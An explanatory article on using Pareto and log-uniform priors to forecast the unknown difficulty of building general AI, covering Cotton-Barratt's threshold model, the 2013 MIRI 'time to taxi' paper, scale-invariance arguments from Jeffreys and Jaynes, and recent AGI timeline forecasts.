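# Pareto and log-uniform priors for the unknown difficulty of building general AI

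## What it means not to know how hard general AI is

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person can, at no greater cost. Tom Davidson uses this definition in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) and, like most people, dates the start of the search for AGI to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop.

Nobody knows how much work building general AI will take. One way to forecast it anyway is to reason from the details of the technology. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* as an example of this approach. It is a draft report that reasons from an analogy with the human brain. Davidson and a few others instead assume that they know almost nothing about how general AI will come about, and that they cannot estimate the effort required even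 to within a factor of ten. To represent this ignorance, they usually choose a Pareto or log-uniform distribution, both of which spread probability over many factors of ten.

### Problems nobody can cost

Giving every child a laptop would be hard for a government, but anyone with a price list and a census could work out roughly what it would take. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt contrasts this with four problems whose difficulty is much harder to estimate: building an economically efficient fusion reactor, proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture, producing a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values. One expert might guess that such a problem would take a thousand years of researchers' work and another might guess a million, and neither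 could show the other to be wrong.

Difficulty is easier to estimate when a task is repeated. Handing out laptops means doing one known task many times, so the errors in the estimate tend to cancel. Similarly, it is easier to predict how long it will take to proofread a 100,000-word book than how long a given page will take. A research question needs to be answered only once, after which everyone can use the answer, so there are no similar cases to average over. Cotton-Barratt thinks the same is true of some political campaigns for systemic change.

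Splitting the problem into parts helps less than one would hope, because a single part may hold nearly all of the difficulty. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement in September 2026, in which the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors each. Every prime meets that condition, but so do 8 and 12. The proof may be half of the work needed to prove Goldbach's conjecture or almost none of it, and nobody can tell which until someone proves the full conjecture.

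Expert opinion is only a rough guide to how hard a problem is. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics includes Goldbach's conjecture and the Lindelöf hypothesis, a claim about how fast a certain function can grow, among the problems that mathematicians generally view as out of reach of current methods. The Lindelöf hypothesis follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of primes. In *数学进入了一个新纪元*, the journalist 龙 (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. The Lindelöf hypothesis is therefore settled while Goldbach's conjecture remains open, and nobody could have told from their shared "out of reach" label which would be solved first.

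### The threshold model

Cotton-Barratt describes a problem of this kind with a single number, its difficulty D, which is the amount of effort needed to solve it. Less effort than that achieves nothing. Once D is known, a graph of success against effort is a step from zero to one at D. Beforehand nobody knows D, so a forecaster has to average over its possible values, and the result is a curve showing the probability of success rising gradually with effort. The disagreement about priors is over the shape of this curve.

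Effort here means whatever input one decides to count, such as calendar years, researcher-years or computation. The Riemann hypothesis took 167 calendar years, but nobody knows how many researcher-years it took.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the model simplifies a good deal, since resources differ in quality and luck plays a part. He expects that a more careful treatment would change the forecasts only a little, but he does not prove it. The Riemann case casts some doubt on this, because a month of Alpöge's work with Claude was plainly worth more than a month of some earlier mathematician's work with pen and paper. But James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, compared the AI's part to the last short stretch of a race that people had mostly run already, in an interview that 龙 reports. His comparison fits the threshold model, in which D covers everything people put into the problem,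 and the final stretch gets the credit because it came last.

A reader of the original post asked whether all-or-nothing success realistically describes technical progress, and Cotton-Barratt granted that it sometimes does not. The objection is stronger for general AI than for Goldbach's conjecture. AI systems take over mental tasks a few at a time, so the point at which success goes from none to complete depends on which achievement we agree to call general AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle which achievement that should be. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but argues that it does not mean AGI has arrived, because a gifted mathematician had to steer the work for months.

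The problem may also have no solution, in which case D does not exist. Another reader asked how long one should expect to practise the levitation spell from the Harry Potter books before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes a solvable problem. He suggests calculating the value of the effort as if a solution exists, then multiplying it by the probability that one does. Davidson's central estimate allows for the same possibility by starting with a 10% weight on general AI being impossible.

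### Four terms

A *prior* is the probability distribution a forecaster gives to D before any work on the problem begins. For general AI, the forecaster has to imagine being in the 1950s or earlier. A *posterior* is the distribution after the forecaster has taken some evidence into account.

The *survival function* is the probability that the problem is still unsolved after effort x:

S(x) = P(D > x)

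It starts at 1 and falls as x grows. It also makes the simplest kind of update very short. If people have spent z on the problem and failed, D must be larger than z, so the forecaster throws away the part of the prior at or below z and scales up the remainder until it totals 1 again:

P(D > x, given D > z) = S(x) / S(z), for x above z

The *hazard rate* is the chance of success per further unit of effort, given no success so far. If f(x) is the probability density of D, then

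h(x) = f(x) / S(x)

A forecaster who wants to know how likely another year of research is to produce general AI needs the hazard rate, which takes into account that earlier research has not succeeded. The prior density f(x) gives how likely success in that year looked before any research began.

Updating on failure requires that people would recognise success if they had it. General AI has no proof checker, and recognising success can go wrong even in mathematics, which does. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Miltiadis Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture in the formal language Lean. Six automatic checks passed the proof, although the conjecture itself remains open.

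### The two distributions

The Pareto distribution has two parameters. One is a minimum m, below which success has probability zero. The other is the tail exponent α, a positive number that sets how fast the remaining probability shrinks:

S(x) = (m/x)^α, for x of at least m

h(x) = α/x

Each time effort grows tenfold, the survival function drops by a factor of 10^α. A small α means a slow drop and a heavy tail. Statisticians call this form a power law. If we don't know the scale of the difficulty, an argument about units of measurement leads to this form.

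The log-uniform distribution needs a lower bound a and an upper bound b, and gives every order of magnitude between them the same probability. With ln for the natural logarithm,

S(x) = ln(b/x) / ln(b/a), for x between a and b

h(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/x))

Under the log-uniform prior, every doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, whether from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

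Three invented distributions, measured in researcher-years, illustrate how these priors differ from the bell curve, or normal distribution, that one might use for the laptops. The first is log-uniform from 1 to 1,000,000, the second is Pareto with m = 1 and α = 0.1, and the third is normal with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300. All have a median close to 1,000, so three forecasters who each used one of them would give nearly the same "fifty-fifty" figure.

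| Difficulty D, in researcher-years | Log-uniform | Pareto | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 16.7% | 20.6% | under 0.1% |
| 10 to 100 | 16.7% | 16.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 16.7% | 13.0% | 49.9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 16.7% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 16.7% | 8.2% | under 0.1% |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 16.7% | 6.5% | under 0.1% |
| above 1,000,000 | 0% | 25.1% | under 0.1% |

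The normal distribution puts practically all of its probability in two rows. Making it wider doesn't help much. With a standard deviation of 3,000, it would still put only about 0.1% on difficulties above 10,000, and it would put 37% on difficulties below zero, which are impossible. A normal distribution on an ordinary scale can represent uncertainty about whether the difficulty is 900 or 1,100, but it is poorly suited to uncertainty about whether it is 10 or 100,000.

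The forecasters disagree sharply once the work has begun. If 1,000 researcher-years have gone by without success, the chance that the next 1,000 will be enough is 99.9% under the normal distribution, 10% under the log-uniform and 7% under the Pareto. A forecaster using the normal distribution thinks that the solution is overdue, while one using either of the other two concludes from the same failure that the problem is probably one of the harder ones.

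The normal distribution's hazard rate rises with effort, from about 0.3% per researcher-year at 1,000 researcher-years to about 0.8% at 1,600. The Pareto's is 0.01% at 1,000 and 0.001% at 10,000, and it keeps falling as effort grows. The log-uniform's falls until b/e, where e is about 2.718 (here some 368,000 researcher-years), and then rises. It rises because a forecaster who is certain that D is below b must consider success increasingly likely in each further researcher-year as effort approaches b. That certainty may not be justified for general AI.

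Both distributions are simplifications of what people actually believe. Cotton-Barratt expects that an honest forecaster's distribution, drawn on a logarithmic scale, would be a fairly smooth single hump. The log-uniform approximates this hump with a flat box, which is simple enough to calculate with by hand. In his drawn example, the box is seldom off by much more than a factor of two in the central range. He finds the Pareto a good starting point for someone who knows essentially nothing about the difficulty, but notes that most people know a little more than that. For example, nobody has a good idea how hard fusion is, but everybody can see that spending another $100 today will not finish the job today. A Pareto distribution doesn't fit that knowledge, because it always leaves a real chance that the next bit of effort will succeed.

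### A test of ignorance

When is a forecaster ignorant enough for any of this to apply? Cotton-Barratt proposes a test. Pick any difficulty X and look at the interval from X to 10X. If the forecaster's prior gives more than 30% to some interval of that kind, the forecaster does have an idea of the order of magnitude after all. In symbols, ignorance requires that

P(X < D < 10X) is at most 0.3, for every X

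The log-uniform distribution in the table passes, since no such interval contains more than 16.7% of its probability. The Pareto also passes, with 20.6% in its most probable interval, though it would fail with a large enough α. The normal distribution fails badly because 99% of its probability lies between 300 and 3,000.

The 30% threshold is arbitrary, and Cotton-Barratt invites readers to raise it for a looser standard of ignorance or lower it for a stricter one. The test is more useful for clarifying disagreements. Someone who objects to a scale-free prior for general AI should be able to name a factor of ten that deserves more than 30%, and explain why it would have deserved that before the work began. Evidence from the work itself belongs in the posterior. Davidson separates the two by imagining a person who has been isolated since 1956 and has been told each year only how many researchers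 and how much computation went into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. This person would have missed nearly everything that makes people in 2026 feel they know something about the question. The resulting estimate is meant as a starting point to which they can add that information.

### The main works

The idea entered AI forecasting in December 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, released a working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen. They used a Pareto distribution for the time until people can see how far off AGI is. MIRI's announcement, *New Paper*, reported their conclusion that this distribution favours short-term strategies more than a normal distribution with the same median would. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt extended their model from AI to any problem of unknown difficulty and added a log-uniform prior.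 Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) measured effort in years, researchers and computation. Its central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, by Jaime Sevilla and Erdil (2022), is about forecasting in general and uses earthquakes as its worked example. For events that have never happened, it recommends a formula in which the chance of getting through t more years without one, after T years without one, is T/(T + t). This is the survival function of a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

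## Choosing the event to predict: the 2013 MIRI model

Before putting a prior on how long a problem will take, a forecaster has to decide what will count as solving it. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) chose the moment when people can tell how much further they have to go to build general AI, which comes before anyone builds it. Their introduction, which MIRI quoted when it released the paper, compares general AI to an aircraft. They try to predict when it "will start taxiing to the runway", not when it will take off. They use a Pareto distribution for the wait until taxiing starts, the "time to taxi".

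### Why not predict arrival?

A Pareto distribution suits a forecaster who has no idea of the scale of a problem, and it doesn't account for what the engineers learn along the way. Suppose that in the field's hundredth year they settle on a design and expect to need eight more years to build it. With α = 1, the Pareto would give only a 7% chance of success within those eight years, and an even chance that the work will take more than another century. Anyone who had seen the plans would use the project schedule instead. Fallenstein and Mennen avoid this problem by predicting when the forecaster's ignorance will end, so their distribution covers only the period in which its assumption holds.

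Their choice also weakens Cotton-Barratt's complaint that a Pareto always leaves a real chance of success from the next bit of effort. In the week after the paper came out, somebody could have had an idea that showed how to build a general AI, even though nobody could have finished building one, because nobody had started. Cotton-Barratt uses the model for the difficulty of making general AI itself, where his complaint fully applies.

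Davidson also predicts arrival, but his remedy is different. His framework can accommodate a belief such as "AGI will visibly not arrive in the next six years, but after that we don't know". The forecaster cuts those six years out of the distribution and scales up the rest. With α = 1 and 57 years of failure, this lowers the chance of success within ten years from 15% to 6%. The remedy works for a forecaster who can rule out the near future and knows nothing else. Fallenstein and Mennen had in mind a forecaster who can see the whole route and therefore needs a different distribution.

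The taxi event also has drawbacks. A reader who wants a date for general AI has to add the time between taxiing and take-off, which the paper does not try to estimate. That time could be long, since people can have a clear idea of how far off a goal is even when it is very far, as with laptops for every child. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) describes the event as a clear sign that human-level AI is imminent, which is narrower than the paper's own wording. Taxiing might also never happen, if a research team stumbled on general AI before anyone saw how close it was.

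### An illustration

AI Impacts reports that Fallenstein and Mennen arrive at a median of about 60 years, depending on the exact distribution, and that they start from an estimate of 60 years since the field began. Those two figures nearly settle the tail exponent. If T years have gone by without the event, the chance that it takes more than t further years is

P(more than t further years) = (T/(T + t))^α

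Setting this to one half gives the median wait:

median = T × (2^(1/α) − 1)

The median equals T only if α = 1. With T = 57, the median would be 24 years if α were 2 and 171 years if α were 0.5. The paper's case for using a Pareto distribution rests on dimensional analysis, a link to stable distributions, and an old rule of Laplace's.

The figures below are illustrative and assume α = 1 and 57 years of failure, from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop to the paper's release in 2013. The chance that the path becomes clear within t years of 2013 is then t/(57 + t). For comparison, the last column uses a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years.

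| When the path becomes clear, counting from 2013 | Pareto | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 15% | 1% |
| Within 30 years | 34% | 9% |
| Within 57 years | 50% | 50% |
| Between 40 and 90 years | 20% | 75% |
| After more than 90 years | 39% | 5% |
| After more than 200 years | 22% | under 0.1% |

The two forecasters share a median, but their distributions differ greatly. The one using a normal distribution expects the event in the second half of the twenty-first century and would be very surprised to see it in 2020 or 2150. The one using a Pareto distribution has an 80% interval from 2019 to 2526.

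An AI-generated abstract of Fallenstein and Mennen in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography gives a 13% chance within 30 years and a 20% chance between 40 and 90 years. No single Pareto distribution yields both. If the chance per year stayed constant, 13% in the first 30 years would imply 17% between years 40 and 90. Under a Pareto the chance per year falls, so the second figure would have to be below 17%. The 20% matches the illustration, but the 13% is far below the illustration's 34% for the first 30 years.

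### The case for short-term strategies

The first row of the table shows why Fallenstein and Mennen want people to put much more weight on short-term strategies. A funder in 2013 might have had to choose between two projects. One is a quick piece of safety research that helps only if the path becomes clear by 2023. The other trains a generation of researchers and helps only if the path becomes clear after 2043. Under the normal distribution, the quick project has a 1% chance of helping and the slow one 91%, so to match the slow one, the quick project would have to do nearly a hundred times as much good when it helps. Under the Pareto distribution, the chances are 15% and 66%, and the quick project would have to do only about four and a half times as much good.

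The slow project is still more likely to matter than the quick one, because the Pareto moves probability from the middle towards both ends and leaves far more of it beyond 90 years than within ten. One reason to favour the short term anyway is that a funder who turns out to have a century can start the slow project later, whereas the chance to do the quick one passes. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *broad timelines* adds that work aimed at an early arrival tends to remain useful if arrival is late, while the reverse is less often true. The commenter is most sympathetic to the counterargument that work on how good the future will be has more leverage if there is more time. Later writers on problems of unknown difficulty have developed this kind of reasoning into more detailed advice.

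The size of the gap depends on which normal distribution one picks, and a standard deviation of 20 years is rather confident for a forecast made in 2013. Doubling it to 40 years raises the chance of an event before 2023 to 12%, but about 8 of those percentage points fall before 2013, and the event had not happened by then.

### Has the path become clear?

MIRI did not expect to reduce this uncertainty quickly. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) suggests that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a 2:1 update on a strategic question such as AI timelines. A 2:1 update doubles the odds, which would raise the illustration's 15% to 26%. Thirteen years later, several groups claim to know much more than such an update would provide.

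The best evidence that the path to general AI is now clear comes from estimates of how much progress remains. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its estimates on time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR uses to rate AI systems by how long their coding tasks would take a person. The group estimates how much computation it will take to reach an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without it. This is close to the estimate of further progress that Fallenstein and Mennen's definition requires. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 after only three months of new evidence. The group's next update shortened its forecasts slightly and reported somewhat more confidence in them.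 Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research.

People have thought general AI was close before. AI Impacts lists a 1970 forecast by the mathematician I. J. Good that it would arrive in 1993, give or take a decade. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge argued that it would take less than thirty years, and in 2007 the AI developer Peter Voss argued that it would take less than ten. All three dates passed without general AI. Recent forecasts, though, have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), the general public and AI experts had all expected slower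 progress. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. That record makes it harder to dismiss current forecasts as premature too.

The case against begins with how much forecasters disagree. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a median of 2050 for an AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and the institute published the survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Ege Erdil, whose work with Sevilla also leads to a Pareto distribution, also expects a long wait. The philosopher Toby Ord reports that Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

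Some of this disagreement is about which event to predict. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the meaning of "AGI" has slipped since the term left the technical literature, and without a definition nobody can say how far away it is. Time horizons are also an imperfect measure of progress, because they differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, points out that those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He wrote this when Claude Opus 4.5 was a current model, so the gap may have changed. Even so, a clear path to an Automated Coder may not help us much in estimating how far away an AI that can do virtually any mental task is.

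Comparing the model with current forecasts gives a rough check on how much of the old ignorance is left. With α = 1, a forecaster who in 2026 still knew only that 70 years had passed without the event would give it a 26% chance by 2050, and general AI would presumably come later. The panel's median gives general AI itself a 50% chance by 2050, and the panel is at the cautious end of the forecasts above. So even cautious forecasters think they know much more than the number of years that have passed. On a loose reading of the event, it has probably already happened. This is less certain on the paper's wording, which requires a clear idea of the remaining progress, because one group's forecast is 2027 and another's is 2050.

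Waiting for everyone to agree would be a poor way to settle this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people hesitate over ambiguous signs of danger mainly because they fear looking foolish in front of others. In an experiment he cites, smoke seeped under the door of a room, and students reacted 75% of the time when alone but much less often in company. A fire alarm solves this problem by making it acceptable to react, and Yudkowsky expects no equivalent for general AI. If he is right, general AI could arrive while experts are still arguing over whether anyone can see it coming. The event in the 2013 model would then need a named judge or group of forecasters before anyone could score it.

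Even when the path to general AI is clear and people understand the mechanism well, the remaining wait may not follow a bell curve, and they may be unable to rule out a long delay. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a feedback loop in which AI research speeds itself up, and which runs away only if the returns to research exceed a threshold. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the margin above that threshold, so the wait exceeds t only if the margin is smaller than some constant divided by t. If small margins are all about equally likely, the probability of this shrinks like 1/t, which gives a Pareto tail with α = 1. In the paper's illustrative calculation, given that the threshold is passed, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

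Whether or not the path has become clear, the outcome tests the 2013 model only weakly. The illustration gave the event a 19% chance by late 2026, so neither outcome would be very surprising. A clear path would count heavily against the normal distribution in the table, which gave about 1%, but that distribution was a weak alternative. A 2013 forecast that assumed a constant chance per year, with the same median of 57 years, would have given 15%. A clear path would favour the Pareto over that forecast by odds of only about 1.3 to 1, and the lack of one would favour the constant-chance forecast by even less.

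## Why ignorance of scale leads to a power law

Suppose two forecasters in 1956 know equally little about how hard general AI is, but one counts effort in researcher-years and the other in researcher-months. If each writes down a bell curve centred on 1,000 of their own units, their estimates differ by a factor of twelve even though they have the same information. They could agree on a unit, but then their forecast would depend on which one they picked. Only one formula lets them use different units and still make the same forecast.

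### The derivation

Let f(x) be the probability density of the difficulty D in some unit. Now switch to a unit c times as large. An effort of x new units is cx old ones, and an interval one new unit wide is c old units wide, so the density in the new unit is c·f(cx). For both forecasters to use the same function, we need

c·f(cx) = f(x), for all positive c and x

Setting x = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c. This holds for every c, so f(x) is proportional to 1/x, which is the log-uniform prior without its bounds. The weight between two difficulties u and v is then proportional to ln(v/u), which depends only on their ratio.

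The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys made the rule well known in his 1939 book *Theory of Probability*. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008), he wanted a prior for positive quantities that stays the same whichever power of the quantity one uses, because some experiments measure the charge of an electron and others measure its square. Difficulty raises the same problem. Suppose D lies between 1 and 1,000 researcher-years. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over D gives 90% to difficulties above 100. A forecaster who spreads it evenly over 1/D, the fraction of the problem completed in one researcher-year, gives those difficulties 0.9%. Jeffreys's rule gives them one third whether it is applied to D or to 1/D.

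The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave the rule a stronger justification in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He starts from the requirement that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. He imagines two observers whose watches run at different speeds, both trying to estimate how often some random event happens. Neither knows anything about the time scale, so they have the same prior information and must use the same prior function, which leads to the equation above with the rate in place of x. Jaynes argues that if a change of scale makes the problem look different to someone, that person was not completely ignorant of the scale. He also corrects Jeffreys by restricting the rule to quantities that set a scale, as D does. Being positive isn't enough, since any quantity can be relabeled to make it positive.

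### Laplace's rule and ten quiet years

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is an older way to forecast something that has never happened. After S successes in T trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). The rule follows from treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. But it requires separate trials, and time and research effort have no natural units to count as trials.

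Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the trouble with an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Two seismologists want the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. Ada counts the decade as one trial without an earthquake and gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Byron counts it as ten trials and multiplies the yearly chances:

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or about 52%

With N trials, the answer is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as the trials get shorter. The seismologists disagree because they started from different priors. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and Byron gave it 1/11. Someone counting in days would have given it about 1 in 3,650.

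A prior proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the rate of earthquakes, removes the need to choose an arbitrary trial length, such as a month or a year. This matters more when there is less data, as Sevilla and Erdil show with earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Using the last three earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gives a 38% chance of no further earthquake in the next seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule applied month by month gives 24%. Using the last fourteen, the 1/λ prior gives 44% and Laplace's rule applied year by year gives 40%. For general AI there are no past successes, so the choice of prior matters a great deal.

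### Averaging over an unknown hazard rate

A power law can also come from a model of how success happens. Suppose every unit of effort has the same chance of solving the problem, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second, but nobody knows what that chance is. If we knew the hazard rate λ, the survival function would be e^(−λx), which has no heavy tail, and past failure would tell us nothing about the future. Since we don't know λ, we give it a prior of its own. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)·e^(−cλ). Averaging the survival function over it gives

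S(x) = ∫ e^(−λx) · c^α λ^(α−1) e^(−cλ) / Γ(α) dλ = (c/(c + x))^α

where the integral runs over all positive λ and Γ(α) is the constant that makes the prior total 1. The result is the Lomax distribution, a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. Once x is much larger than c, it is practically a power law with tail exponent α.

The forecaster's hazard rate is now α/(c + x), which falls as effort grows. With α = 1 and c = 10 researcher-years, it is 10% per researcher-year at the start, 5% after ten years of failure and 1% after ninety. The true λ has not changed, but a high λ would probably have produced a success by now, so the forecaster comes to believe that λ is low. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still, and stresses that such a change can be entirely in the observer's beliefs. For α = 1, *Survival Times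 and Probabilities* points out that c has the same effect as c extra units of observed survival. The forecaster therefore starts as if they had already seen c researcher-years of failure.

The exact shape of the prior on λ matters little. Ord shows that if λ is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the tail is again a power law, with α = 1. The hazard rate doesn't have to be constant either. If it grows in proportion to the effort already spent, but by an unknown factor, the tail is still a power law, with exponent 2. The power law disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially. It also disappears if the forecaster is certain that λ is above some floor, because the heavy tail depends on the possibility that λ is far smaller. A forecaster who is sure that every researcher-year has at least a one-in-a-million chance of success will have an exponential tail after a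 few million researcher-years.

### What MIRI's three arguments add

Fallenstein and Mennen give three arguments for a Pareto distribution. The one based on Laplace's rule is the averaging argument above, which explains why failure should lower our estimate of the hazard rate.

Dimensional analysis needs no model of research at all. Suppose that a problem is unsolved after an effort T, and let g(r) be the chance that it is still unsolved at rT. If T is the only quantity of effort the forecaster knows, g can't depend on the size of T, because there is nothing to compare it with. Getting from T to 6T means getting from T to 2T and then tripling that, so g(6) = g(2)·g(3). In general,

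g(rs) = g(r)·g(s)

Since the chance of survival can't rise with effort, this implies g(r) = r^(−α) for some α ≥ 0. If α > 0, this is a Pareto distribution. The exponent has no units, so an argument about units can't determine it.

The argument from stable distributions applies to problems with several parts. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same shape, apart from stretching and shifting. The normal distribution is stable, and every other stable distribution has a power-law tail. Ord describes a case proposed by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's health drifts up and down at random until it hits a floor and the thing dies. The lifespans then follow a power law with α = 1/2. Research progress could drift similarly until it reaches the level needed for success. If the problem has two equal stages, the total wait has the same distribution as the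 wait for one stage, stretched by a factor of four. A forecaster using this model can therefore choose the shape without deciding whether general AI is one problem or two. But a stable distribution for a quantity that can't be negative must have α below 1, so this argument doesn't lead to the α = 1 that matches the paper's median of about 60 years.

### An infinite total

A serious defect of the prior 1/x is that its weights don't add up to a finite number. The weights between 1 and M total ln M, which grows without limit as M increases. The weights between 1/M and 1 also total ln M, so the prior is improper at both ends. Jeffreys suggested letting infinity rather than 1 stand for certainty, but Robert and colleagues reject this because every finite range of difficulties would then have probability zero.

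An improper prior can still be useful if the evidence makes its total finite. Past failure rules out all difficulties up to z, the effort already spent, which removes the infinity at the low end but not the one at the high end. If D can't be more than M times z, the chance that D is below 100z is ln 100 / ln M. This is 33% if M is a million, 17% if M is 10^12, and 2% if M is 10^100. With no cap at all, a forecaster who insists on strict invariance and knows only that people have failed so far must put the chance of success within any finite effort at zero.

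The same thing happens with the success rate λ, where failures count against high values but leave infinite weight near zero. Sevilla and Erdil give the chance of no success in the next t years, after S successes in T years, as (1 + t/T)^(−S). With S = 0 this equals 1 for any t, which they call absurd.

Jaynes finds this kind of conclusion less strange. He considers a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar and sees one small sample of its contents dissolve in water. The chemist infers that all of it will dissolve, while Laplace's rule gives only a 2/3 chance that the next sample will. Jaynes's own prior, which is also improper, fits the chemist's inference. He thinks it suits someone who isn't yet sure that both outcomes are physically possible, while Laplace's prior suits someone who is. But knowing that general AI is possible doesn't fix the forecast, because it only rules out a hazard rate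 of exactly zero, and the infinite weight is on tiny positive rates.

In one of Jaynes's two interpretations of the infinite total, complete ignorance is an idealisation. No practical problem stays the same when we go from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy, so the invariance holds only over a limited range. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* similarly treats the improper prior as the limit of a proper one that covers several orders of magnitude around the values of interest. For D, this gives a bounded log-uniform distribution.

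Jaynes prefers to treat 1/x as a baseline to which the forecaster adds whatever else they know. He picks the distribution with the most entropy relative to that baseline, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond the stated facts. If the only facts are a lower and an upper bound, the result is the log-uniform distribution. If they are a minimum m and the average of ln(D/m), the result is a Pareto distribution in which α is 1 divided by that average. For example, a forecaster who expects D to exceed the minimum by an average of two orders of magnitude gets α = 0.22. Both priors can therefore start from 1/x, but each also requires the forecaster to know something about the scale of D.

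### The virtual success

Sevilla and Erdil solve the problem by adding one success that never happened. The chance of seeing an event in a short interval is proportional to λ, so pretending to have seen one multiplies the prior by λ. This turns 1/λ into a constant. After T years of failure, the chance of no success in the next t years becomes

∫ e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t) = (1 + t/T)^(−1)

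The first of their two justifications is to apply Laplace's rule with shorter and shorter trials. As the trials get shorter, the seismologists' answers of 2/3 and 11/21 approach one half, which is what the formula gives when t equals T. This makes the forecast independent of the trial length, but it relies on Laplace's assumption that all values are equally likely, now applied to rates, and doesn't derive that assumption from ignorance of scale.

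The second justification is a simple version of Solomonoff induction, a method that gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. Each hypothesis here is that success comes after k steps, so the program only has to specify k. In a standard code this takes about 2·log₂(k) binary digits, and each extra digit halves the weight, so the weight is proportional to 1/k². Adding up the weights beyond N steps of failure gives the same formula. However, this result depends on the choice of code. More economical codes need only slightly more than log₂(k) digits, so the weight shrinks barely faster than 1/k, and the chance of success within any fixed multiple of N falls towards zero as N grows.

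Robert and colleagues note that a prior proportional to 1/√λ also works when no events have occurred. It amounts to half a virtual success. After T years without success, the chance of none in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−1/2). After 70 years without general AI, one virtual success gives a 12.5% chance of it within the next ten years and a median wait of 70 years, while half a virtual success gives 6.5% and 210 years. Neither forecast depends on the unit of time, so scale invariance gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

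Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule does badly when there was good reason to expect a long wait, because the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely. They also advise against using it to look much further ahead than the period of observation. One year after the Dartmouth workshop, the rule would have given general AI a 50% chance of arriving within another year and a 91% chance within ten. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50% chance that Laplace's rule gives to the first trial with a lower probability.

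### Belief and frequency

These derivations use no data about how hard research problems have turned out to be, and a sceptic may also doubt their premise. Any forecaster can change units without using a scale-free prior. A bell curve centred on 1,000 researcher-years becomes one centred on 12,000 researcher-months, and no probability changes. Jaynes accepts this, since the rules of probability already determine how a prior must change with its units. Requiring the formula itself to stay the same is a much stronger demand, which makes sense only for someone who has no idea of the scale. People in 1956 had some idea, since nobody expected building general AI to take only ten minutes.

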